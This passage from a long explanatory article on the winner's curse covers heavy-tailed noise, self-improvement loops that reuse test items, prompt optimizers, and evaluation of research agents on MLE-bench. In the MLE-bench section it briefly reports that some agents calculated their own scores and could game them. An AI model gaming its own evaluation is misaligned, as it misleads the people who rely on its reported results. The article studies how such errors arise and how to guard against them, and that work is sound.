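is the rate at which its logarithm falls. For normal noise with standard deviation e, ψ(t) is t/e² and grows without limit. For Laplace noise with scale b it is constant at 1/b. For Student-t noise with ν degrees of freedom it is about (ν + 1)/t for large t, which shrinks to zero.

Suppose half the candidates are good (true value 1) and half are bad (true value 0). A candidate that scores 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. With normal noise, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, so the candidate is almost certainly good. With Student-t noise, the two errors are nearly equally common, so the score is only weak evidence of whether the candidate is good. The table gives the probability that a candidate is good, using noise with a scale of one and, for Student-t noise, three degrees of freedom.

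| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Even in the normal regime, the winner improves slowly as N grows. If true values are spread continuously up to a maximum, the winner's average distance from it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(2 ln N). In the Student-t regime, the best N can be small. Gui and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad candidates, the winner is best at N = 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. The amount of noise hardly changes these figures and mainly affects how good the best winner is.

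The winner's true value also falls back to the average as the search grows if nearly all errors are normal but a small fraction come from a heavy-tailed distribution, because those rare errors produce nearly all the extreme scores. Making the fraction smaller only delays the decline. If one result in 10,000 has such an error, a search of 100 candidates has at most a 1% chance of containing one, so its results will look good. Gui and colleagues conclude that good results up to one size of search can never prove that a larger search is safe.

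Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014) had found parts of this pattern earlier in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, which studies how to pick an informative variable out of many by its noisy score. They proved that with bounded true scores and power-law noise, the top-scoring variable among very many is no better than a random pick, whereas normal noise does not have this effect. They then simulated a case in which one variable in ten is informative. With normal noise, the chance of picking a useless variable fell steadily as the number of variables grew. With Student-t noise, it fell to a minimum and then rose, so choosing the best of a random subset could work better than choosing the best of all.

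El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of the log-normal distribution, whose tail is lighter than any power law but heavier than an exponential. Their numerical results suggest that the selected candidates get better, then worse, then better again, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The theorem of Gui and colleagues covers log-normal tails and groups them with Student-t tails, so if the second improvement is real, it cannot last.

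### How the regimes looked in simulations

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of true values, noise and correlation between score and quality. For each combination, they ran searches of up to 512 candidates on 20,000 simulated candidate sets. Their main test covered 54 combinations in which true values were spread evenly over a fixed range, as the theory assumes. As the number of candidates grew, the winner peaked and then got significantly worse in 24 combinations, and kept improving up to 512 candidates in 20. In the other 10, it levelled off or the result was unclear.

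The winner kept improving in all six combinations with normal noise, and Laplace noise never produced a significant decline. Student-t noise with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every level of correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, the winner was still improving at 512 candidates, although the theory says that it must eventually decline. The return to the average follows N^(−1/ν), which at N = 512 is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. A heavy-tailed distribution can therefore be harmless in any search of practical size.

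More accurate scores delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the best search size rose from 12 to 32 as the correlation between score and quality rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The loss between the peak and N = 512 fell from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true values.

The results were more mixed when true values followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Only 17 of 54 combinations showed a significant decline, and 31 kept improving. As in the earlier calculations, the result depends on how the tail of the true values compares with the tail of the noise.

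### Noise that is largest for poor candidates

The three regimes assume that good and bad candidates have equally noisy scores. If bad candidates have noisier scores, even normally distributed noise can make selection worse than a random pick. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the winner's true value approaches the true value of the candidates with the noisiest scores. Those candidates are the most likely to score far above every true value, and a modest advantage in quality cannot make up for much smaller noise.

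They tested this with normal noise that was about 7.4 times as large for the worst candidates as for the best. In four of six combinations, the winner's average true value peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32, then fell significantly within 512 candidates. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations. Since the best possible candidate was 1.73 standard deviations above the average, the winner ended up worse on average than a random pick. When they made the noise largest for the best candidates instead, the winner kept improving in all six combinations.

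An ordinary check of the scores may miss this problem. In one of the four failing combinations, the scores still ranked 83% of candidate pairs correctly. Most pairs lie in the middle of the distribution, while a large search picks from the extreme top.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the noise has zero mean and the same variance for every candidate but heavier tails for candidates with lower true values. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the measurement errors would not reveal the problem.

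### Tests on real candidates

Gui and colleagues found that failures were rare with real AI answers. In one experiment, a small language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers, given either the question and answer or the answer alone. Choosing from more answers never led to a significant decline when the reward model was given the question.

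In the only clear failure among the 16 conditions, one reward model was given the answers to the competition problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because the researchers also changed the conversation format in this condition. When they kept the original format and replaced the question with a placeholder, accuracy fell by less than one point and the decline was no longer significant.

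A second test used 13 reward models to score published answers from four language models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average. All six exceptions were in programming.

| Reward model, programming task | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost by choosing from 32 |
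|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |

For the last four, a random answer was better than the highest-scoring one. The highest-scoring wrong programs were not obviously broken. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to have valid syntax and to define the requested function. These models seem to have given polished programs higher scores, though the comparison does not prove it.

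Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails. The scores that a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model were close to normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret but still consistent with a light tail. Since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too, they think the error is probably light-tailed. But their guarantee of good outcomes also requires the error to be independent of quality, an assumption they say seems false in practice.

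These tests concern AI answers and the models that grade them. The same mathematics applies to research results, but the errors have different causes, so the failure rate may not be as low there.

### Heavy-tailed gains in online experiments

The best evidence for heavy-tailed true gains comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which tests proposed changes by showing them to a random group of users. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the article published as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), analysed about 1,505 of these experiments. It estimates that the true quality of ideas follows a Student-t distribution with between one and two degrees of freedom. The tail of this distribution is so heavy that the variance is infinite, and a few ideas account for most of the total gain.

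The tail index of true gains affects how a company should test ideas. If it is above 3, the first few users assigned to a test add little, so it is better to run a few large experiments. If it is below 3, even a small test will detect the ideas that matter most, so it is better to test many ideas with fewer users each. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that Bing's average experiment was unnecessarily large. They also say that Bing could run 20% more experiments by no longer filtering out ideas before testing them. When noise is light-tailed, a laboratory whose ideas have heavy-tailed true gains has a similar reason to try many methods once each.

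The model assumes normal noise, which is reasonable for Bing because the average experiment had about 20 million users, and averages over so many people are usually close to normal. But the assumption also affects the main finding. If a software fault made a useless change look spectacular, normal noise could not explain the result, so the model would classify the change as a spectacular idea. Some of the heavy tail could therefore come from faulty experiments.

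Bing's most profitable change shows how hard it is to tell a large real gain from an error. It raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and set off an automatic alert that usually indicates a bug.

Even large samples can have heavy-tailed noise. If a few customers or products account for much of the total, a single one can move the average. Tripuraneni and Perrault (2021) report that such data are common in large experiments at technology and logistics companies, including in Amazon's supply chain. They argue that analysts should cap extreme observations or give them much less weight.

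Incentives also matter. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that most work on A/B tests assumes a single experimenter and ignores the interests of people who propose and test their own ideas. Researchers who evaluate their own methods are in the same position.

### Which case fits AI research

In AI research, measurement errors and true gains probably both have heavy tails. The noise from a limited set of test questions is light-tailed, because a score averages over hundreds of questions. But bugs, leaked answers and broken graders occasionally produce errors many times larger than that noise. A few ideas also produce gains far larger than those from the usual refinement.

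The error in a percentage score is bounded, so it never has a heavy tail in the strict mathematical sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as heavy-tailed if it can take large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range. For research results, the practical question is then how often large errors occur compared with real gains of the same size.

Consider again a laboratory whose true values and ordinary noise both have a standard deviation of one point. Suppose each result also has a 1% chance of a bug that adds 20 points.

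| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the bug | Winner's true lead without bugs | Winner's true lead with bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The laboratory selects a slightly worse method from 100 candidates than from 10, because with 100 a bug usually decides the winner. With 1,000 candidates, about ten have the bug. It adds the same 20 points to each, so the laboratory in effect picks the best of those ten, and the selected method improves again. If bugs varied widely in size, the candidate with the largest bug would usually win, and most of this improvement would disappear.

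Suppose that one idea in 1,000 is truly worth 20 points. Errors of that size are ten times as common, so a result that stands 20 points above the rest has a 1 in 11 chance of being real. If the laboratory's checks catch 95% of the bugs, the chance rises to two in three. A 20-point gain can therefore be much more trustworthy in one laboratory than in another, even if both use the same test and have equally good ideas. Trustworthiness may also depend on the size of the gain. Within one laboratory, most 2-point gains could be real and most 20-point gains false, or the reverse.

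Errors in research may also skew upward. Inventors have a reason to look for a bug when a promising method does badly, but may not when it does well, so they fix bugs that lower scores and miss bugs that raise them. If badly built methods also have more bugs, the poorest candidates will have the largest errors, as in the simulations where selection did worst.

### What data would settle the question

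Published records cannot show whether true gains or errors have the heavier tail, because the unimpressive results are missing and each record combines a true gain with an error. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty on a platform that recommends stories to users. The platform's data cannot show the tail of how well stories match viewers, because they cover only stories that the ranking system chose to show, and averages over many viewers hide individual extremes.

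A heavy tail in the scores could come from the true values or from the noise, and even a complete list of scores would not be enough to tell which. Tweedie's formula can estimate true values from the distribution of scores, but only if the noise is normal and its size is known. Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations of task and reward model would benefit from a limit on the number of candidates. Given one combination that would benefit and one that would not, a measure based on the correctness of the top-scoring answers ranked the first higher 98% of the time. The spread of the top scores alone did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

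A laboratory can measure the noise separately by testing changes that should have no effect, such as renaming a variable in the code, because any apparent gain is then an error. To identify the regime, Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of poor candidates that score above each level. The curve bends down more and more steeply for normal noise, becomes a straight line for Laplace noise and flattens out for a power law. A laboratory could make the same plot with changes that have no effect, as long as they pass through the same code and graders as real ideas.

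The most direct evidence would come from rechecking every result above some size. The fraction that are real estimates A/(A + B) without any assumption about the shape of the tails. The recheck needs independent code and an independent grader, because rerunning a faulty program with a new random seed repeats the bug.

Large errors are rare, so all these methods need many results. In simulations in *The Price of Isolation*, a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 gave similarly shaped curves over the whole range the researchers could simulate. If a laboratory checks 100 results and finds no large errors, the true rate of large errors could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a search of 1,000 candidates would contain about 30 large errors.

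## Repeated selection on the same test set

So far, each selection has happened only once, with someone testing a set of candidates and keeping the best. AI developers often select repeatedly using the same test questions. They change a system, score the new version, keep it if the score went up, and repeat. Many AI systems now run this loop on themselves.

1. **Propose.** A language model writes K altered versions of the current version. It may alter an instruction, a stored memory, a tool or a program.
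2. **Score.** The loop runs every altered version on the n test items of the selection set.
3. **Decide.** The loop keeps the highest-scoring altered version if it beats the current one. Otherwise it keeps the current one.

The next round normally uses the same n items. Researchers call the rule in the third step greedy acceptance.

### How error builds up

The invented loop below starts with a version whose true accuracy and score are both 60%, and tests one candidate per round.

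| Round | Candidate's true accuracy | Candidate's score | Score to beat | Decision | True accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 67 | 60 | Keep | 60 |
| 2 | 65 | 66 | 67 | Reject | 60 |
| 3 | 58 | 70 | 67 | Keep | 58 |
| 4 | 63 | 64 | 70 | Reject | 58 |

The current version's score rises from 60 to 70 while its true accuracy falls from 60 to 58. The loop also rejects both candidates that would have been real improvements.

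The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the current version's error. In round 1, the current version's error averages zero because nobody selected it using these test items. Once the loop has accepted a candidate, the current version's score is usually too high, and later candidates have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible mechanism "lock-in". It in effect raises the threshold for acceptance, which excludes worthless changes and some good ones. The threshold rises less if a rewrite behaves much like the version it came from, because it then gets many of the same items right by luck.

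If the loop stores its scores, the current version's score can never go down, because the loop only replaces a version with a higher-scoring one. A steadily rising score is therefore not evidence that the versions are improving.

Suppose a loop tests four candidates in each of 20 rounds, all versions have a true accuracy of 60%, and their errors are independent. The final version is the best of 81, counting the starting version, and κ₈₁ is about 2.43. With 16 test items, a score has a standard deviation of 12 points, so the final score is about 30 points too high. With 256 items, it is about 7 points too high. Real rewrites of one instruction share many errors, so the overstatement should be smaller.

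Drawing fresh items every round removes the hurdle, but the loop can then keep accepting rewrites that lower true accuracy. Suppose every rewrite is truly 2 points worse than the version it replaces. The loop tests four per round on 16 fresh items, and each measured gain has a standard deviation of 8 points, with half of the variance common to all four. The formula in Hu and Tang's model implies that the loop accepts a rewrite in about 70% of rounds. True accuracy then falls by 1.4 points per round on average, even though every accepted rewrite shows a measured gain.

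The error in an accepted change's measured gain is also larger when the change is harmful. If a change lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise, its measurement is unbiased, but it still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain is 1.53 standard deviations too high on average.

### Selection scores and held-out accuracy

Hu and Tang tested these ideas on loops in which a language model rewrites its own instruction. The models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." and ran for 20 rounds with four rewrites per round. The held-out set was another 600 items per task that the loops never used.

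In exploratory runs, the researchers scored every rewrite on the held-out set. The first rewrite was often better than the original short instruction, especially on TREC. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and on average later rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. With 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites in its round was real.

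Hu and Tang pre-registered the main study's design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first of 336 runs, but they finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs were complete. They drew a new held-out set and repeated each configuration eight times. The rewriting model's examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows the average results of greedy acceptance in percentage points. The gap is the final version's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

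| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The gap shrank in all four settings when the selection set grew. The decrease was statistically significant in all but Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 is also the clearest example of a stalled loop. With 16 items, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

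The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, though it required 16 times as much evaluation. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Greedy loops had made results on Banking77 worse in the exploratory runs, but the confirmatory runs did not reproduce this loss, so that hypothesis failed too.

The way error built up over the rounds fits the idea of a hurdle. With 16 items, the changes that loops accepted in round 1 had measured gains that were 9.1 points too high on average. The normal model, which used a separate pilot to estimate how good rewrites usually are, predicted 9.0, though it was off by up to six points in individual settings. Changes accepted later, against a version that had already won on the same items, added only 5.2 points of error each, compared with the 9.7 the model would have predicted on fresh items. The total error still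 grew, from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the second half of the run.

It is less clear that the hurdle makes the loops reject real improvements. In the late rounds of the exploratory runs, 14% of candidates scored higher than the current version on the held-out items, by up to 1.8 points, and the loops accepted almost none of them. Even 600 items are too few to reliably detect a gain that small, so many of these candidates may have been no better than the current version. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new selection items every round, and the final gain did not rise.

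The problem also occurs with newer models. Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B try to improve an instruction that was already good. In the four planned runs per task, loops with 16 items showed gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the measured gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

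### Two prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are published programs that search for better instructions. GEPA has a language model reflect on mistakes and revise the instruction, then returns the version that scored best on a validation set it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 searches a fixed list of candidate instructions. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. The table compares gains on a 16-item validation set with gains on held-out data.

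| Search | Task | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA from a short instruction | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA from a short instruction | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA from a short instruction | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA from its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 |

With 256 validation items, GEPA's two figures differed by at most 3 points in these comparisons. These results concern the validation scores that a user sees when running the program. They do not cast doubt on the gains in the paper that introduced GEPA, which come from separate test sets.

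The small validation set did not make GEPA's instructions worse. With a budget of 2,250 evaluations, its held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set is noisier, but scoring a program on it takes fewer evaluations, so GEPA collected 91 programs instead of 9. MIPROv2 has a nearly fixed list of candidates, so it doesn't benefit from a small set in this way. Its held-out gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better in all five runs. A small validation set can therefore be good enough for a broad search even when its scores are useless for reporting progress.

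### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most changes are harmful, a loop should accept a change only when its score is more than slightly higher than the current version's. The threshold has the same form as the one for a laboratory whose ideas are mostly worse than its baseline. In the pilot runs for the 1.5B model on TREC, later rewrites were on average 9.4 points worse than the current version, with a spread of 7.1. If the noise in a measured gain is 8 points and independent between candidates, a measured gain is likely to be real only if it exceeds about 12 points.

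Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules in the pre-registered study.

- **Bayes gate:** estimate each candidate's true gain from its score and the pilot results, and accept the best candidate if its estimate and its measured gain are both positive.
- **Select-then-confirm:** choose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accept it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.
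- **McNemar's test:** count the items that only the candidate gets right and those that only the current version gets right, and accept the candidate if chance would rarely produce so lopsided a count.

None of these alternatives reliably improved on greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. On TREC, McNemar's test scored 7.4 points lower than greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one.

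McNemar's test did poorly because, at the usual 5% level, a candidate needs at least five items in its favor even with none against, and five is nearly a third of a 16-item set. In 16 TREC runs, the test accepted three changes, none of them harmful. Greedy acceptance made 41 changes, seven of them harmful, but the gains from the good changes outweighed the losses.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, is more optimistic about strict rules. PACE treats each decision as a betting game that starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by 50% whenever only the candidate solves an item and shrinks by 50% whenever only the current version does. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The loop can therefore check the stake after every item and stop early without invalidating the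 test.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, a selection set of 40 problems, and another 120 problems for checking each decision. In one design, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them showed no improvement on the checking problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In the other design, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them had no benefit, while PACE made almost no changes. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance, but the larger ones showed no clear loss.

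These results conflict less with Hu and Tang's than they seem to. The planted improvement was more than 50 points, so almost any test would detect it, and the second design had little improvement to detect. The TREC loops offered several moderate gains, which a strict test tends to miss. ZayxShawn acknowledges this drawback: when the planted gain was only 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and greedy acceptance captured all 18. The 5% guarantee also covers only one candidate on its own items. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the best of several candidates is chosen before testing or the items are reused over many rounds.

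*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes another paired test, which accepts only some of the changes that the paper's baseline would accept. It also rejects changes that bring gains but break items the agent already solved.

A cheaper remedy leaves the loop alone and corrects its report. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the late-stage one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This costs 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 items. In those loops the selection set overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and the 64 new items removed this bias. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, though, and the average true gain was only 6.2. (SIREN, a method for putting error bars on the outcome of such a search, also relies on held-out items.)

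All of Hu and Tang's loops edit short instructions, and their largest model has 27 billion parameters. A program can check the answers to every task, and no task involves writing software or acting over many steps. Larger agents could have noisier scores, which would make the winner's curse worse, or there could be more real improvements for them to find.

### Audits of self-improving agents

Some of the noise in these loops comes from the model itself. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with no training in between, one answer per problem and random sampling switched off. Six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Most of the changes came from how the server groups simultaneous requests. Sending requests one at a time reduced the share of changed results from 8% to 2%.

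A popular measure of new abilities did even worse. It counts a problem as newly learned if the old model failed all 128 attempts and the new model succeeds at least once. When the untrained model was tested twice, 7 of 25 hard competition problems counted as newly learned. Requiring two successes reduced that count to zero, but the false rate was still 5.8% across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself. The researchers had nearly made their own selection error by choosing a threshold that happened to work on one set of noise.

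They then pooled 1,408 attempts per problem as a baseline and compared real training methods against it. Training on a stronger model's answers improved between 8 and 11 of 22 problems that the untrained model almost never solved, while three forms of self-training improved between 0 and 2.

Agents that learn from experience may vary even more between runs. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of two methods in which an agent writes notes after each web-browsing task and consults them later. Adding the notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, because early luck affects which notes the agent writes. With the better method, ReasoningBank, the standard deviation between runs on one group of 180 tasks rose from 2.0 to 3.3 points. Reporting the best of three such runs would overstate the result by about 2.8 points.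 The method's average gain on the whole benchmark was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero with three runs.

That gain also depended on the order of the tasks, since the benchmark starts with easier ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered performance by 4.5 points. Repeating the original experiment would not have revealed this, because every repetition would have used the same favorable order.

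*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined loops that rewrite an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools and software around the model. Earlier studies had often reported a new harness's score on the same tasks used to search for it. The researchers split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer tasks, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 held out for testing. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the held-out tasks was 63.2% with both the original harness and the new one.

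This is good evidence against a large general improvement, but 34 tasks cannot rule out a small one. The harness had gained only about 2 points even when the search and the final test used the same tasks. A second comparison is stronger evidence against harness evolution, because it shows that most of the apparent benefit came from having more attempts. When each method could use the tests to pick its final answer from five attempts, the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks, and harness evolution solved at most 79.0%.

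The same idea worked in long games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules, letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. Each figure is the best score during a run, but the comparison method was scored the same way and had the same budget, so selection alone is unlikely to explain such large gains. Winning a game is also a real success at that game, but the experiment doesn't show whether the new harness would help in others.

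### Research agents on MLE-bench

Agents that do machine-learning research run keep-if-better loops for hours or days. A common test for them is MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent trains a model and submits predictions for a hidden test set, and it earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original competition. As *MARS* (2026) explains, an agent that receives no validation set must make one from some of its training data. It then tries to maximize the validation score as a substitute for the test score.

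In 2025 Toledo and co-authors measured the effect of this substitution. They let the agent search as usual, then chose its final submission by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The difference is a form of regret, since the agent had already found better solutions but did not submit them. The true regret is probably somewhat smaller, because choosing by test score also favors solutions that were lucky on the test. A misleading validation score can also send the search in the wrong direction before the final selection (*ScienceFlow*, 2026).

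Hambardzumyan, Toledo and colleagues list several causes besides luck. Agents calculated their own scores and could game them, bugs inflated some results, and random differences in how agents split the data let worse solutions be chosen. Their agent, AIRA2, splits the available data once, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final solution. A separate program scores the solutions, and the agent never sees the answers. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, AIRA2 placed better than 81.5% of entries on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier agent.

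The paper concludes that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the validation data, caused the earlier decline. If so, developers could address the decline by reducing noise, without limiting the search. AIRA2's higher ranking alone does not prove that noise was the cause, because AIRA2 also used more processors in parallel and gave its agents more freedom to debug. The researchers tested the parts separately and report that each was necessary.

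A more sophisticated search does not necessarily help. Toledo and co-authors found that advanced search methods did not significantly outperform greedy ones when agents used fixed prompts, though noisy scores may have hidden a difference. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best one.

Results on hidden test sets also show that these agents have improved. In the table of published results in *Pro² Agent* (2026), an agent from 2025 wins medals in 29.3% of the competitions, while the new agent wins them in 76.0% when given 48 hours. The comparison mixes different models and amounts of computing, but luck on a validation set cannot produce a medal on hidden data. Small differences are less certain. The new agent's lead over the next one is 5.3 points, or four competitions, and comes from one run. Like the official leaderboard,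 the table excludes submissions that used feedback from the test set. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) takes similar precautions by reporting held-out results and standard errors on four benchmarks.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Thousands of researchers have tuned their methods on the same few public test sets. Two studies from 2019 found that this had produced much less false progress than many people had feared.

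Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The pattern across models suggests that the drops were not mainly due to overfitting. If researchers had mainly adapted to the old test images, the newest models would have lost most of their advantage on the new ones. Instead, the ranking stayed almost the same, and a gain on the old test usually came with a larger gain on the new one. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

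Kaggle competitions provide a more direct test. Participants can see their scores on one part of the hidden data throughout a competition. The organizers use a second part only once, to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al.) compared the two scores in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Mania and co-authors offered an explanation the same year in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Because such models share most of their errors, luck raises the top score among a thousand of them much less than it would among a thousand independent models.

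The size of the test matters at least as much. ImageNet researchers usually report accuracy on 50,000 images. At 75% accuracy, the choice of images gives a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the top score among 1,000 equally good and independent models would be only 0.6 points too high. On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the standard deviation at 70% accuracy is 4.9 points, and with 16 items it is over 11. ImageNet's good record is therefore weak evidence about a loop that makes 80 comparisons on 16 items.

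Moritz Hardt, who co-authored the Kaggle study and the explanation based on model similarity, has since written a book on benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

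Reusing a test set inflates results more when people combine information from many scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will score about 54%. But the person can reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote among the 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60%, although it reflects no knowledge of the subject and the same method would score about 50% on new questions.

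Blum and Hardt designed a defense against such attacks in *The Ladder* (2015). If a new score beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, a leaderboard that uses the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a step of 2 points and a previous best of 50%, only one random sheet in ten would get a new score, and after the first success the next would need more than 54%. The attacker would usually get new scores for only one or two of the 100 sheets, far too few for a useful vote.

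Blum and Hardt also proved a limit on the error of the best published score. For k submissions and n test items it is of the order of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The expression depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so the guarantee remains useful for a large test even after many submissions. It is weak for small tests. With 80 submissions and 16 items, the expression is 0.76, or 76 percentage points.

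The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Hardt and co-authors published in *Science* in 2015, protects a data set against a wider range of questions. An analyst explores the training data freely and checks each finding through a program that has access to the held-out data. If the training and held-out figures are close, the program returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out figure with a little random noise. Each noisy figure uses up part of a fixed budget, and the analyst needs new data when the budget runs out. The method can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

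Both methods work by withholding small differences, so neither suits a loop with very few test items. The threshold has to be larger than ordinary sampling error, which on 16 items is greater than most of the gains a loop is meant to detect. ZayxShawn adds that an autonomous loop rarely has fresh labeled data to replace a holdout it has used up.

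## Correcting the winner's score by shrinkage and adjusted intervals

The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit the winner's curse during selection. Once someone has picked a winner, a reader can estimate how much of its score is error, or someone can retest it on fresh data. Estimating the error takes fewer resources than retesting, but it usually depends on information about the losing candidates.

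### Shrinkage

In the normal model, the real part of a candidate's lead over its group is on average a fraction equal to the reliability. The corrected estimate of its true value is therefore

m + s²/(s² + e²) · (x − m),

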